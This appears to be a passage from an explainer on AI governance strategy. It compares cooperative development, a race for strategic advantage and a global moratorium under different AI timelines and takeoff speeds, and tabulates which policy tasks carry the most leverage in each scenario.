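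Expecting a higher risk in China is reasonable because its one-party government has fewer independent courts and no competitive national elections. Such a large difference is much harder to justify nineteen years from now, when either country's politics could have changed a lot. Mia also suggested that strong state control of information might instead protect a society from dangerous ideologies created with AI. Will makes similar assumptions about China, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than if they had disagreed about China and still reached the same order.

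### Three global strategies

Timelines and takeoff speed also affect what governments should try to do together.

| Strategy | When it looks best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative development:** many developers work under shared rules and build defences before dangerous AI spreads | Long timelines, slow takeoff and fairly easy alignment | Attackers outpace defenders, or one country breaks the rules |
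| **Strategic advantage:** one country or alliance tries to build advanced AI first under central control | Short timelines, fast takeoff and rivals who won't cooperate | An arms race, with no backup if the central project fails |
| **Global moratorium:** countries stop development above an agreed level | Very short timelines or very hard alignment | Secret development, or a sudden jump when the ban ends |

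Cooperative development needs a slow takeoff because defences work only once many people have adopted them. It is also the easiest strategy to switch away from, because countries that already share rules can tighten them into a moratorium, while a country that has spent five years racing its rivals will struggle to win back their trust. If timelines are long, starting the race early could provoke rivals without securing a lead that lasts until human-level AI.

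The case for a moratorium is strongest if takeoff will be fast, but countries would then have the least time to negotiate one. A slow takeoff gives them more time and evidence, although it may make the danger seem less urgent. A partial moratorium could be worse than none if it stopped only the most careful developers.

This comparison treats all three strategies as possible but leaves out how likely each is to be adopted, which is a large omission. On a one-year timeline, a moratorium might be the best outcome, but pursuing it would be a poor use of an official's time if nothing that official did could bring it about. Multiplying by leverage corrects for this, because an effort's leverage includes its chance of working.

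### Which policy tasks suit each scenario

| Scenario | Tasks with the most leverage |
|---|---|
| **Early arrival, fast takeoff** | Improve safety rules inside the leading companies; protect model weights; settle who can order a halt to training |
| **Early arrival, slow takeoff** | Turn existing drafts into law; strengthen cyber defences; get incident reports to people who can act on them |
| **Late arrival, fast takeoff** | Keep testing teams funded through quiet years; track unused computing power; develop ways to verify a treaty |
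| **Late arrival, slow takeoff** | Train officials; help promising politicians win junior offices; build ties with Chinese safety researchers; prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue |

If AI arrives early, a few companies will probably build it with chips from a few suppliers, so persuading a small number of executives can make a large difference. By 2045, there may be many more developers, and some may belong to governments. National policy and treaties would then matter more than any one company's rules.

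The choice also depends on who is doing the work. A security chief at an AI company can protect a model's weights this month, while a student who hopes to run a government ministry can do very little to affect what happens in 2027. Even if both think early arrival is more likely than not, the student should probably still prepare for a career in government.
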